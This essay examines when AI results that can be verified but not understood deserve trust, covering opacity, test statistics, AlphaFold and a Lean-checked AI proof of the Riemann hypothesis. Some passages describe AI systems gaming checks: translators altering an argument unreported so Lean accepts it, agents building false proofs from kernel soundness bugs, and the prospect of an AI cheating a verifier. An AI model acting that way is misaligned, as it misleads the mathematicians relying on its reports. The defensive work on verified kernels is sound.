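# Trusting AI results that can be checked but not understood

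## Checking a result without understanding it

AI systems now produce results that people can test even though nobody can follow how the systems reached them. Examples include mathematical proofs, candidate drugs, weather forecasts and predicted protein shapes. Since the 2000s, philosophers of science have debated when it is reasonable to rely on such results, first from computer simulations and then from machine learning. A similar problem arose earlier in medicine. As Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues note in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), people used aspirin long before they understood it.

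Suppose a government asks an AI system for two things: a drug that slows a lung disease, and a reform of the state pension that keeps it solvent for fifty years and treats each generation fairly. The system returns a molecule and a draft bill, and nobody can retrace how it arrived at either. What would show that each answer is good?

There is a settled procedure for testing the molecule. Chemists make it, toxicologists test it on cells and animals, and doctors then give it to a randomly chosen group of patients and compare them with patients who didn't receive it. If the treated patients keep more of their lung function and the side effects are tolerable, the drug works, however the AI system arrived at it. There is no equivalent test for the pension bill. Actuaries can check its arithmetic and economists can run it through their models, but a country adopts one pension reform at a time,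 and nobody can observe what would have happened under another (the counterfactual). People also disagree about what the reform is for, so a worker of 25 and a pensioner of 80 may accept the same forecasts and still want different bills.

### Opaque and verifiable

A result is verifiable if people can check whether it is correct without knowing how it came about. A system or an argument is opaque if people cannot in practice follow its steps, even when they can see what goes in and what comes out.

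The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard account of opacity in 2009, writing about computer simulations. He called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that matters for knowing the result. Often the person could learn. For example, a biologist who cannot explain a microscope can ask an engineer. Humphreys called a process "essentially" opaque if human beings, given their nature, could never know all of those elements. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two reasons for this ignorance. A person may lack access to the steps because a computer creates and discards them too fast, or may have a record of every step but lack the time and mental capacity to check them.

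Opacity can have more ordinary causes. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use the researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of machine learning itself. Disclosure could remove the secrecy and education could reduce the illiteracy, but neither would make a very large neural network easy to follow.

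An opaque system can also produce output that is not opaque. The molecule and the pension bill both come from an opaque system, but a chemist can draw the molecule and a lawyer can read the bill. A computer-generated mathematical proof can be too long for anyone to read through, which makes the output opaque as well. Of the three, the bill is probably the easiest to read and certainly the hardest to test, and it would still be hard to test if we could see all of the system's inner workings.

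### Kinds of check

An independent check is a test by people or tools that do not rely on the system, or the company, behind the result. Each check tests against a specification, an exact statement of what counts as passing, and the specification may differ from what people care about. The main kinds are:

- Formal checking. Software goes through a proof or program and accepts it only if every step obeys fixed rules. For mathematics this software is a proof assistant, such as Lean, in which a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem that people had in mind.
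- Controlled experiment. Researchers change one thing and compare. In a randomised controlled trial they assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so that a difference in outcome larger than chance would explain points to the treatment. The finding is an average, for the outcome they measured and for people like those who took part.
- Track record. Someone records a system's predictions before the events and scores them afterwards. This takes many predictions of the same sort, with outcomes that arrive soon enough to be useful.
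- Inspection by a trusted party. An auditor, regulator or expert examines the system or its result on behalf of people who cannot. Durán and Formanek treat expert knowledge on its own as a rather weak source of reliability, because it can be idiosyncratic.
- Reproduction by others. A separate team repeats the work, or reaches the same result by another route. Durán and Formanek cite a comparison of two epidemic simulations for Italy, one of which modelled individual people and the other whole populations. Agreement counts for less when both teams share data or assumptions.
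- A vote of those affected. Voters or their representatives accept or reject a proposal. A fair vote can give even the losing side reason to treat the outcome as binding, a quality called legitimacy, which correct advice does not confer by itself. The vote does not test whether the proposal will work.

A new drug normally goes through experiment, inspection and some reproduction before doctors prescribe it. A pension bill gets inspection and a vote.

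### What a run of successes supports

Testing can yield a number even when the system is a complete black box. Suppose testers try a system on *n* independent cases and see no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 passes the bound is 3/300, or 1% (the exact figure is 0.99%). A system with a 1% failure rate would pass 300 tests in a row only about 4.9% of the time. Supporting a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 passes with no failures. One failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

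The result depends on the testers being able to recognise a failure and on the cases being independent, since 300 scans of one patient provide much less evidence than scans of 300 patients.

The tests must also resemble the conditions in which the system will later be used. Véliz and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that has correctly learned that people in a certain postal district have more severe cancers because of a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes, and the system starts to overstate the severity of cancers there. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have threatened anyone, and the error is hard to spot because an unnecessary operation can look like a successful one. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial would expose it. A system can also receive inputs that no tester thought of. In 2018 Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small printed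 patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster.

Finally, the system must not behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did until 2015. Their software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced the exhaust gases only during the test, so repeating the same test would not have revealed the problem.

The calculation gives almost no information about a decision taken once. With *n* = 1 the exact bound is 95%, so a single success is compatible with a process that fails nineteen times in twenty, and before the decision there is not even one success to count. The system's good record on 300 other questions supports a failure rate only for questions of that kind, and a pension reform is not a random draw from them. Even a well-supported failure rate of 1% leaves open whether this reform will be one of the failures. A country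 with one pension system also cannot spread the loss over other cases, as an insurer with thousands of policies can.

### Reliability and accountable people

Durán and Formanek argue that, under certain conditions, a good test record is enough to justify believing an output that nobody can explain. They build on reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a bad machine is luck, but a good cup from a reliable one makes the next cup more likely to be good.

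Durán and Formanek apply this to results that no one can survey, and call their view "computational reliabilism". The grounds for belief come from outside the computation: verification (does the program solve its equations correctly?), validation (do the results match the world?), agreement between differently built models, a history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also require researchers to be able to defend these grounds, so anyone who relies on a test must have reasons to think the test reliable. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

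Durán and Jongsma extend the argument to medicine and reject the most common alternative, having a second program explain the first. Such a program may produce a heat map of the features behind a diagnosis, but it is another computation, and a doctor is no better able to tell whether the map is faithful. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, share the worry, since several explanation methods can agree and all be wrong. They are also less satisfied with testing than Durán and Jongsma, because it is unclear how to judge whether the evidence is sufficient and varied enough. This is a serious gap in the reliabilist position. The 3/*n* rule gives the number of tests needed for a stated failure rate but does not measure their variety.

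In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) offer a partial answer from astronomy. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio telescopes, samples its targets so sparsely that very different images fit the same data. Machine learning could speed up the analysis. They would trust it only where other methods provide independent checks, but with those checks in place they see little need to make the software explainable. They are more worried about simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Astronomers do not fully understand why these simulations succeed or fail, and machine learning that depends on them would have the same problem.

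Durán and Jongsma limit their claim to belief. A reliable diagnosis may justify a doctor in believing that a patient has cancer without settling whether to give chemotherapy. Véliz and colleagues accept this distinction between belief and action but doubt that the two can be kept separate in practice. A system that recommends chemotherapy may have a built-in judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can find it. Similarly, the pension bill's split of costs between generations may depend on weights that no one chose openly.

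Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a different objection. No member of a large research team can vouch for the whole result, so scientists have to trust each other. Koskinen follows the philosopher Annette Baier in separating trust from reliance, since people can be betrayed by a colleague they trust but only disappointed by a tool they rely on. Scientists may use instruments they do not understand because somebody else understands them and takes responsibility for them, much as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. No one can take full, informed responsibility for an essentially opaque AI system, because even its developers do not know everything that matters for its output.

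As Koskinen recognises, the objection applies only where scientists use an AI system's output itself as evidence. If the system only suggests a hypothesis and researchers then justify it by separate means, its opacity does no harm. The lung drug would be such a case, because the evidence for it comes from the trial.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen's standard for responsibility is too strict. Parents are responsible for damage their three-year-old causes, even though they don't understand the child's brain, which is more complex than any existing AI. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, they could not be responsible for their own conclusions. Under the weaker requirement Peters proposes, developers take responsibility when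 they design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably, and independent auditors can check that they have done so. Peters also warns that the stricter standard could excuse companies from blame for products they chose to build.

The comparison with children is the weaker part of this reply, because parents who pay for a window their child broke give nobody a reason to believe what the child says. The comparison with researchers is harder to answer, although Koskinen had already argued that scientists do not accept a colleague's private thought process as a justification and expect public reasons that others can examine. Peters responds that such reasons are often reconstructed after the fact, and that explanation software can supply something similar. Koskinen rejected this in a further exchange, and also denied that developers can answer for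 processing they cannot follow. Peters defended both points again in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024).

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, takes a position between them. Relying on an opaque system requires that trustworthy researchers have properly tested its reliability, but it does not require trust in someone who understands the system. This seems the most defensible view. It keeps Koskinen's accountable people and gives them a job that people can do. It also means that a company's report of its own tests is weaker support than the same figures from outsiders.

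### AlphaFold and scientific knowledge

Ortmann's example is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. By 2020 the main public database held about 170,000 protein structures, most from slow and costly laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million, covering nearly all known proteins, and that year its developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Nobody has extracted from the system a general principle of how proteins fold.

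AlphaFold had passed a demanding independent check, a contest called CASP in which research groups predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog critical of claims about AI, researchers at CASP regarded a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy, and AlphaFold 2 was the first system to reach it. But the contest covered a small sample, and most of the 200 million predicted structures have no laboratory result to compare them with.

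Are those untested predictions scientific knowledge? Zakharova, in the preprint *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, sets out three claims that look plausible separately and cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, that is, beyond the reach of every human being.

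The case for counting AlphaFold's predictions as knowledge is that scientists use them as they use laboratory structures. The opposing view is that knowing a prediction is true requires a known theory behind it. This requirement explains why astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061, while someone holding a lottery ticket doesn't know that it will lose, however long the odds. On this view, a high success rate supports a claim about predictions in general, but not about one particular protein. It would also be odd to count the contents of a sealed box as scientific knowledge if no one could ever open it.

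Zakharova gives up the ban on strong opacity, arguing that AlphaFold has in some form captured a principle of protein folding, and that this principle belongs to scientific knowledge even though no human knows it. The philosopher Alexander Bird's account of scientific knowledge supports this argument. Bird treats such knowledge as a property of science as a social system. It must take the form of propositions, pass through mechanisms that filter out falsehoods, and feed into further research or action, but no individual has to hold it in mind.

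Much depends on whether AlphaFold contains such a principle. Zakharova assumes for the sake of argument that it does, but the network may instead rely on statistical shortcuts that predict shapes well without matching how proteins fold. Zakharova considers and rejects a less demanding option, which is to count untested predictions as knowledge when they come from enough data by methods that reliably filter out errors. Zakharova objects that this only restates that AlphaFold is reliable, but reliability may be enough for someone who needs a structure.

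In practice, scientists are more cautious than the word "knowledge" suggests. Zakharova reports that most scientists who use AlphaFold take its structures at face value, but the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project cites a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6% of structural biologists said they usually or always trust its results. The two reports may describe different groups, since structural biologists are best placed to find errors. In drug discovery, chemists use predicted structures to design molecules without first confirming the structures, then test the chosen molecules in the laboratory. A wrong structure is likely to lead to a failed experiment, so they can accept the prediction as a working assumption. For many proteins, a laboratory could determine the true structure if enough depended on it, but a government that doubts its pension reform cannot order an equivalent measurement.

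### When deference is rational

Someone with access to a reliable AI system still has to decide how much weight to give it against their own judgement. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two policies. One is "AI preemptionism", under which the user replaces their own reasons with the system's verdict. The argument for it is that if the system is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's opinion lowers accuracy.

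In a made-up example, an AI system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and a doctor 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 23% of cases, and the system is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. A doctor with no other information should therefore side with the system. But the doctor is right in the other four, about one disagreement in six, and replacing the doctor entirely discards any information that could identify those cases.

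Lange also fears that users will come to see an opaque system as infallible, that they will be unable to notice when it leads them astray, and that experts who stop reasoning for themselves will lose the skill to catch its mistakes. The alternative is to treat its output as strong evidence alongside the user's other evidence. The user defers by default to a system of demonstrated reliability, and withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations:

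- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last of these is hard to apply because the user of an opaque system can rarely tell what information it used. A doctor who knows that a patient has just returned from a malaria region can at least check whether that fact was in the input. Lange concludes that few current systems easily meet the standard, but that narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come close.

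No one has compared the results of an AI system's pension reforms with those of the alternatives, so pension reform is not a domain in which such systems have been validated. That alone rules out deferring to the AI by default on the pension bill. Legislators could still read the draft, test its arithmetic and debate it as they would any other proposal.

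## A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one has read through

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. Working with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. No paper accompanied the note. The proof consisted of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, and nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics announced that they had full confidence in the proof.

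Hardly any other field has a check as strict as the one this proof passed. Mathematicians still disagree about how much it settled.

### What Riemann conjectured

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1 it is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

In the 18th century Leonhard Euler rewrote this sum as a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*⁻ˢ), for each prime number *p*, which is why the function carries information about primes. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and correspond to points in a plane, and asked where it equals zero. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann thought very likely, is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2 and so lie on a single vertical line.

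Its best-known consequence is a limit on the error in an estimate of how many primes there are up to *x*. The estimate is a function called the logarithmic integral, li(*x*). Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error is smaller than (√*x* ln *x*)/(8π) for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. For *x* equal to a trillion, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million in a count of about 37.6 billion.

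Before the proof, computers had located more than twelve trillion of the non-trivial zeros, all of them on the critical line. Number theorists still wanted a proof, because a long run of successes can mislead in mathematics. For example, li(*x*) overestimates the number of primes up to *x* at every *x* from 2 upwards where anyone has counted them, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it underestimates the number infinitely often.

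### What Alpöge released

According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the note describes the argument only in fragments. The argument builds on Stepanov's method, which proves a similar hypothesis for curves over finite number systems by constructing polynomials that vanish many times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one group to another.

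The work took from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. Someone who read a page a minute for eight hours a day would need about 17 months to read it.

The Lean files contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and not a single comment. They lead up to five main theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis. The other four concern its generalised version for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. (Mathematicians often use the name "Generalised Riemann Hypothesis" for a much broader family of functions, which Alpöge's theorems do not cover.)

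The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. In the note, Alpöge rejected the cynical reading of that timing, but the company clearly had an interest in the result, so it mattered a good deal whether outsiders could check it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, roughly a description of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that kind. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Larger proofs are built from pieces like these. To check a proof, the kernel computes the object's type and compares it with the statement. This requires no mathematical insight, and anyone who runs the kernel on the same file should get the same answer.

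Mathematicians using Lean usually write short commands called tactics, which run outside the kernel and search for a proof object. An AI system can write the same commands. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof object, the kernel rejects it, so no one has to read 17 million lines to find out whether the proof is valid.

The proof builds on Mathlib, Lean's community library. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors. An earlier formal proof, of Hales's own theorem on the densest way to stack spheres (the Kepler conjecture), took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

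### Is the formal statement the right one?

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog of the Xena project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean. Buzzard lists four questions to ask before believing a theorem because of Lean code, especially code written by an AI system. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Is the proof valid?

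Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the question about the statement. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A hasty author might write in Lean that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. Lean compiles this without an error, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and both sides are 0 when *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3.

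People would discover that mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose the author had accidentally added the condition *c* < *a*. Then *c*ⁿ would be smaller than *a*ⁿ alone, so the kernel would accept a very short proof of something labelled "Fermat's Last Theorem". The kernel can't check what the author meant, so a person has to read the statement.

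Reading a formal statement can be a big job. One of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. In October the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. Its essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would have made the catalogue false and therefore unprovable.

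The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described in a journal 16 months before the proof appeared. The statement is that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to return a value for every input.) This specification is about as good as one can be, because Alpöge and Claude did not write it and the people who did had no proof to fit it to.

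Volunteers also found a way to test it indirectly. An older theorem shows that the hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than *e*^γ *n* ln ln *n*, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Someone had already formalised this equivalence. The volunteers joined it to Alpöge's proof, and Maier reports that the combined result passed its own check. Because Robin's inequality involves no complex numbers, far more people can confirm that its formal version means what it should.

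### OpenAI's October release

The Lean code that accompanies a paper sometimes has little to do with it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with new results. Its models spent an average of about three hours on each paper. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the site Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that people treated the problems as solved on the day of release, before other mathematicians could examine the solutions.

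Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some formalisations were complete. He had no reason to expect the remaining files to fail, but people had not yet asked the four questions about many of them. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

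Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may follow a different route from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's September proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down, and find that the Lean proof does not correspond to the prose proof. An AI system that translates prose into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the output, and it can get there by changing the argument without reporting the change. A Lean certificate therefore covers only the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, and an expert can still read a two-line statement correctly.

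Alpöge's release avoided this problem in an odd way, since he published no prose proof for the code to disagree with.

### Does the code compile and prove that statement?

Compiling a proof with millions of lines can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the machine, because code from an AI system could in principle delete files or do other damage.

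Many people with large machines volunteered to check the Riemann proof. Sutherland had compiled all 175,187 files without errors by the afternoon of 20 November (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). According to the communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people reported the same result within a day, and their machines all produced an identical export, a plain file of raw proof steps. Sutherland's copy unpacks to about 62 gigabytes.

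Code that compiles may still prove something other than what its title suggests. A file can define its own object called "RiemannHypothesis", change the meaning of a symbol, or add the desired conclusion as an axiom. With 17 million uncommented lines, nobody could rule this out by reading. The volunteers used three safeguards instead:

- They wrote a short "challenge" file that contains the five statements, draws only on Mathlib and leaves the proofs blank. Two separate tools then compared it with the export and confirmed that Alpöge's theorems were exactly those statements.
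- They listed every axiom on which the five theorems depend. There were three, all standard in Lean. One is a form of the axiom of choice, and the others are rules for treating equivalent things as equal. A gap in the proof would have shown up on this list, because Lean records any unproved step as an extra axiom.
- Sutherland compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in use with the official copies, byte for byte, in case someone had altered a definition in the library itself.

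### Can the kernel be wrong?

Buzzard's last question, whether the proof is valid, comes down to trust in the kernel. Ramana Kumar had weakened that trust in July 2026, four months before the Riemann proof, by producing a Lean "proof" that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing an odd *N* with 3*N* + 1, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof, and so did nanoda, an independently written kernel. But the proof was invalid, because Kumar had found a soundness bug, a flaw that lets the kernel accept a false statement. Once a kernel accepts one false statement, it can be made to accept any other.

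Lean's developers fixed the bug on 28 July and published a detailed account on 1 August. According to the notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in The Lean Language Reference, the second kernel, Nanoda, did not help because it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar wrote a single proof that exploited both.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, used the episode to attack the idea of a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares it to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that the spare doesn't work either when the first car breaks down. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and considers a smaller kernel the better remedy. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the bug was in those rules. Some other proof assistants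 construct such types from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot lead to a contradiction.

The case against large kernels is strong, but the claim about second checkers soon needed revising. In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported three more soundness bugs in Lean. The notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe all three. An OpenAI agent built two false proofs from one bug, and nanoda caught both. Nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited a second bug, although developers believed that lean4lean, another independent kernel, would have rejected it. The third bug was in Lean's memory management and did not affect kernels that don't share that software. So a second kernel sometimes helps, and several differently built ones help more. All three bugs required a deliberately constructed input, which an honest user would be very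 unlikely to write by accident.

An AI system might deliberately write a false proof that the kernel accepts if it were under pressure to deliver a proof and found cheating easier. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner reports not having seen any AI agent try this without being told to, but took the possibility seriously enough to build con-leche, a kernel that comes with a mathematical proof of its soundness. Con-leche is one of four additional kernels that now ship with Lean, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The soundness proof shows that anything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from ordinary set theory. This covers both programming mistakes in the kernel and flaws in Lean's logic. It does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner wrote a second version, con-ron, in a different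 programming language, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm.

All of this was in place about five weeks before Alpöge's announcement. The table gives the results for the original 17-million-line proof.

| Kernel | Soundness proof | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own | no | accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | no | accepted the full export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | close to completion | accepted all files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
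| con-leche | yes | accepted the full export in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | yes, by way of con-leche | accepted the full export |

Checking was still incomplete when the communities issued their statement on 21 November. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that shipped with Lean could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, so volunteers had to use newer versions. Lean's own kernel had accepted the files one by one, but its much slower run on the complete export was still going on the morning of 22 November. Maier reports that Buzzard was also waiting for the official comparison tool to finish. No kernel had rejected anything. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero".

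Con-leche is not a fully independent check. Claude, which found the proof, also wrote con-leche and its soundness proof, under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran the tests using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But nanoda, lean4lean and Lean's own kernel come from people outside Anthropic. The export is also public, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test without help from Claude or Anthropic. The Riemann proof could be wrong only if it exploited a different undiscovered flaw in each of several kernels, or if ordinary set theory, which nearly all of modern mathematics already relies on, were inconsistent.

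### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument fifty years ago. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that every map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, and that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest counterexample. A computer took more than a thousand hours to check the arrangements. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that because no mathematician could survey the computer's part of the proof, belief in the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment.

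Appel and Haken could explain their strategy from the start, but nobody could read through the case-by-case work, and the programs that did it had no kernel to check them. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq in 2005, 29 years after the original. Alpöge's proof passed a check of that standard in about a day, but no one can explain why its argument works.

### What a proof is for

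In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede regard this as a fundamental defect. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a reader can go through the steps alone and see that the conclusion follows. For that, a proof has to be intelligible, and mathematicians have to be able to share it and build on its ideas. Ordinary written proofs have gaps and small errors, and the usual explanation for why they are still convincing is that someone could in principle turn them into complete formal proofs. This has made the formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians should respond to the flood of AI-generated formal proofs by looking for a different ideal, one that includes insight.

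This argument is less convincing about taking other people's word than about insight. A number theorist who doubts the communities' statement can download the export, run con-leche on it and have an answer in a few minutes. Reading the 250,000-page prose version would take the same person more than a year. Human mathematics also includes proofs that perhaps nobody has read in full. The original classification of finite simple groups took more than 10,000 journal pages by about a hundred authors. Those who use it trust that somebody understood each part, but there may be much of the Riemann proof that nobody has understood yet.

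Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Following the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, Friedman describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who refuses to be persuaded until the argument leaves no choice. Lean automates the sceptic's role. But a human sceptic learns something by trying to refute a claim and failing, and a person who reads "accepted" on a screen does not go through that process. This seems right, but it concerns what the reader gains and gives no reason to think the theorem might be false.

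Hales, by contrast, writing in October before the Riemann proof, said that what matters most is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization". A formal proof serves that purpose very well. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 method for deciding whether a number is prime is guaranteed to be fast and correct only if the generalised hypothesis holds for Dirichlet *L*-functions. Alpöge's theorems prove that it does. A programmer can now rely on Miller's method without an unproved assumption and without knowing what a theta lift is. Thousands of other published results that assumed the hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved assumption either.

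But to extend the proof to the wider families of *L*-functions that it leaves out, a number theorist needs to know which step is special to Dirichlet *L*-functions and which steps would carry over. The kernel's check doesn't show this.

Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, had foreseen the situation in a July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. In the written version, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao starts from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and finds it inadequate. Mathematicians also want the solutions to be verified, clearly explained, digested and accepted by other mathematicians, and eventually worked into the standard theory that students learn. When proofs were scarce, these goals went together, because anyone who solved a hard problem had to understand the solution. AI systems can meet some of these goals without the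 others, because they can produce and check proofs much faster than people can absorb them. Tao warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain, and one appeared about four months later.

Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof as "incomplete" until somebody is able to explain it well, and a successful check in Lean does not change that. By that standard, Alpöge's proof was incomplete on 20 November, and by his own account he could not have given the talk. "Incomplete" is a better word than De Toffoli and Duede's "empty" because it doesn't imply anything about whether the theorem is true, and it implies that people can finish the remaining work.

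Tao also doubts that better AI writing will finish it for them. In a human proof, the author tends to apologise, change notation or take unusual care over a lemma where the argument is hard, so readers learn where to slow down. A polished AI-written text may present routine and difficult steps equally smoothly, which makes it easy to read but hard to learn from.

### A shorter proof and an unfinished explanation

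Work on explaining the proof began almost immediately. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same five theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length, and a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Both are shorter than the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, but the compact edition would still fill about 1,500 pages of dense code at 50 lines to a page.

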